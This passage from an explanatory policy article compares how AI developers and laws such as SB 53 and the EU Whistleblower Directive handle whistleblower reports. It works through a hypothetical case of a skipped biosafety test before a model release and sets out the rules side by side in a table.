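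The Future of Life Institute recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. It found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which included 16 questions on whistleblowing, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

These grades are a rough guide to which companies take the subject seriously, but they don't show whether a company answers the people who report to it. Each grade combines several factors, one of which has little to do with whistleblowing. AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive, but OpenAI's overall governance grade was below Anthropic's. None of these developers appears to publish how many concerns it received last year or how many of the people who raised them got an answer. Boeing publishes at least the number of concerns its ethics office receives.

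### A skipped test

Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large AI developer finds that the company released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company had promised in its published framework to run this test before every release. She reports this through the anonymous channel on Monday 1 March 2027. The company hires an outside evaluator, who delivers a 50-page report on 20 May. The evaluator confirms that nobody ran the test and adds that a product director had approved skipping it to meet a launch date.

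Under SB 53, she should get updates around the start of April, May and June. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk, and the company broke the law when it broke its own framework. In the first two updates, the company might say only that it is investigating and has hired an evaluator. The June update must include the company's actions, so it must mention the test if the company has run it by then. It doesn't have to mention the product director or why the company acted. The company must also give her report and its response to the officers and directors within the quarter, but it doesn't have to attach the evaluator's 50 pages.

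If she worked for the company's French subsidiary, and it had at least 50 workers, the directive would require the company to acknowledge her concern by 8 March and give her feedback by 8 June. The feedback must include the grounds for the company's decision. An honest explanation would include the outside evaluator's confirmation of the omission, so she should learn that she was right. The company could leave out the director's name to protect his rights, but it would struggle to explain its decision without disclosing the finding.

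If the company were OpenAI and no statute applied, she would receive an acknowledgement by 3 March and an update by 31 March, when the evaluator would barely have started. As AIWI describes the policy, OpenAI does not commit to writing to her again about a safety concern, so she might never learn that the report exists.

| Rule | When she hears | What the company must tell her | Right to the evaluator's text |
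|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Within seven days, then within three months of the acknowledgement | What it has done or will do, and on what grounds | No |
| SB 53 | Every month | The status of the investigation and the actions it has taken | No |
| OpenAI's policy, as AIWI describes it | Within two business days, then within 30 days | An update | No |
| The panel's recommendation to Boeing | In a "timely" way | Progress, and how it resolved the report | No |

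Ontario's right to copies of safety reports would probably not help her either, because it covers occupational health and safety, and this test concerns danger to the public. She therefore depends on the company's goodwill. These rules do not stop the company from showing her the relevant pages, with the product director's name removed, under the confidentiality agreement she has already signed.

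Without those pages, she could misread an accurate reply. Suppose she had reported that the company skipped the test for two models, but the terms it agreed with the evaluator named only one. In June the company writes to her, accurately, that it has completed its investigation and run the missing test. She takes this to mean that both models have been tested. She would have learned from the evaluator's first page, which lists the one model under review, that the other was still in use and that nobody had tested it.
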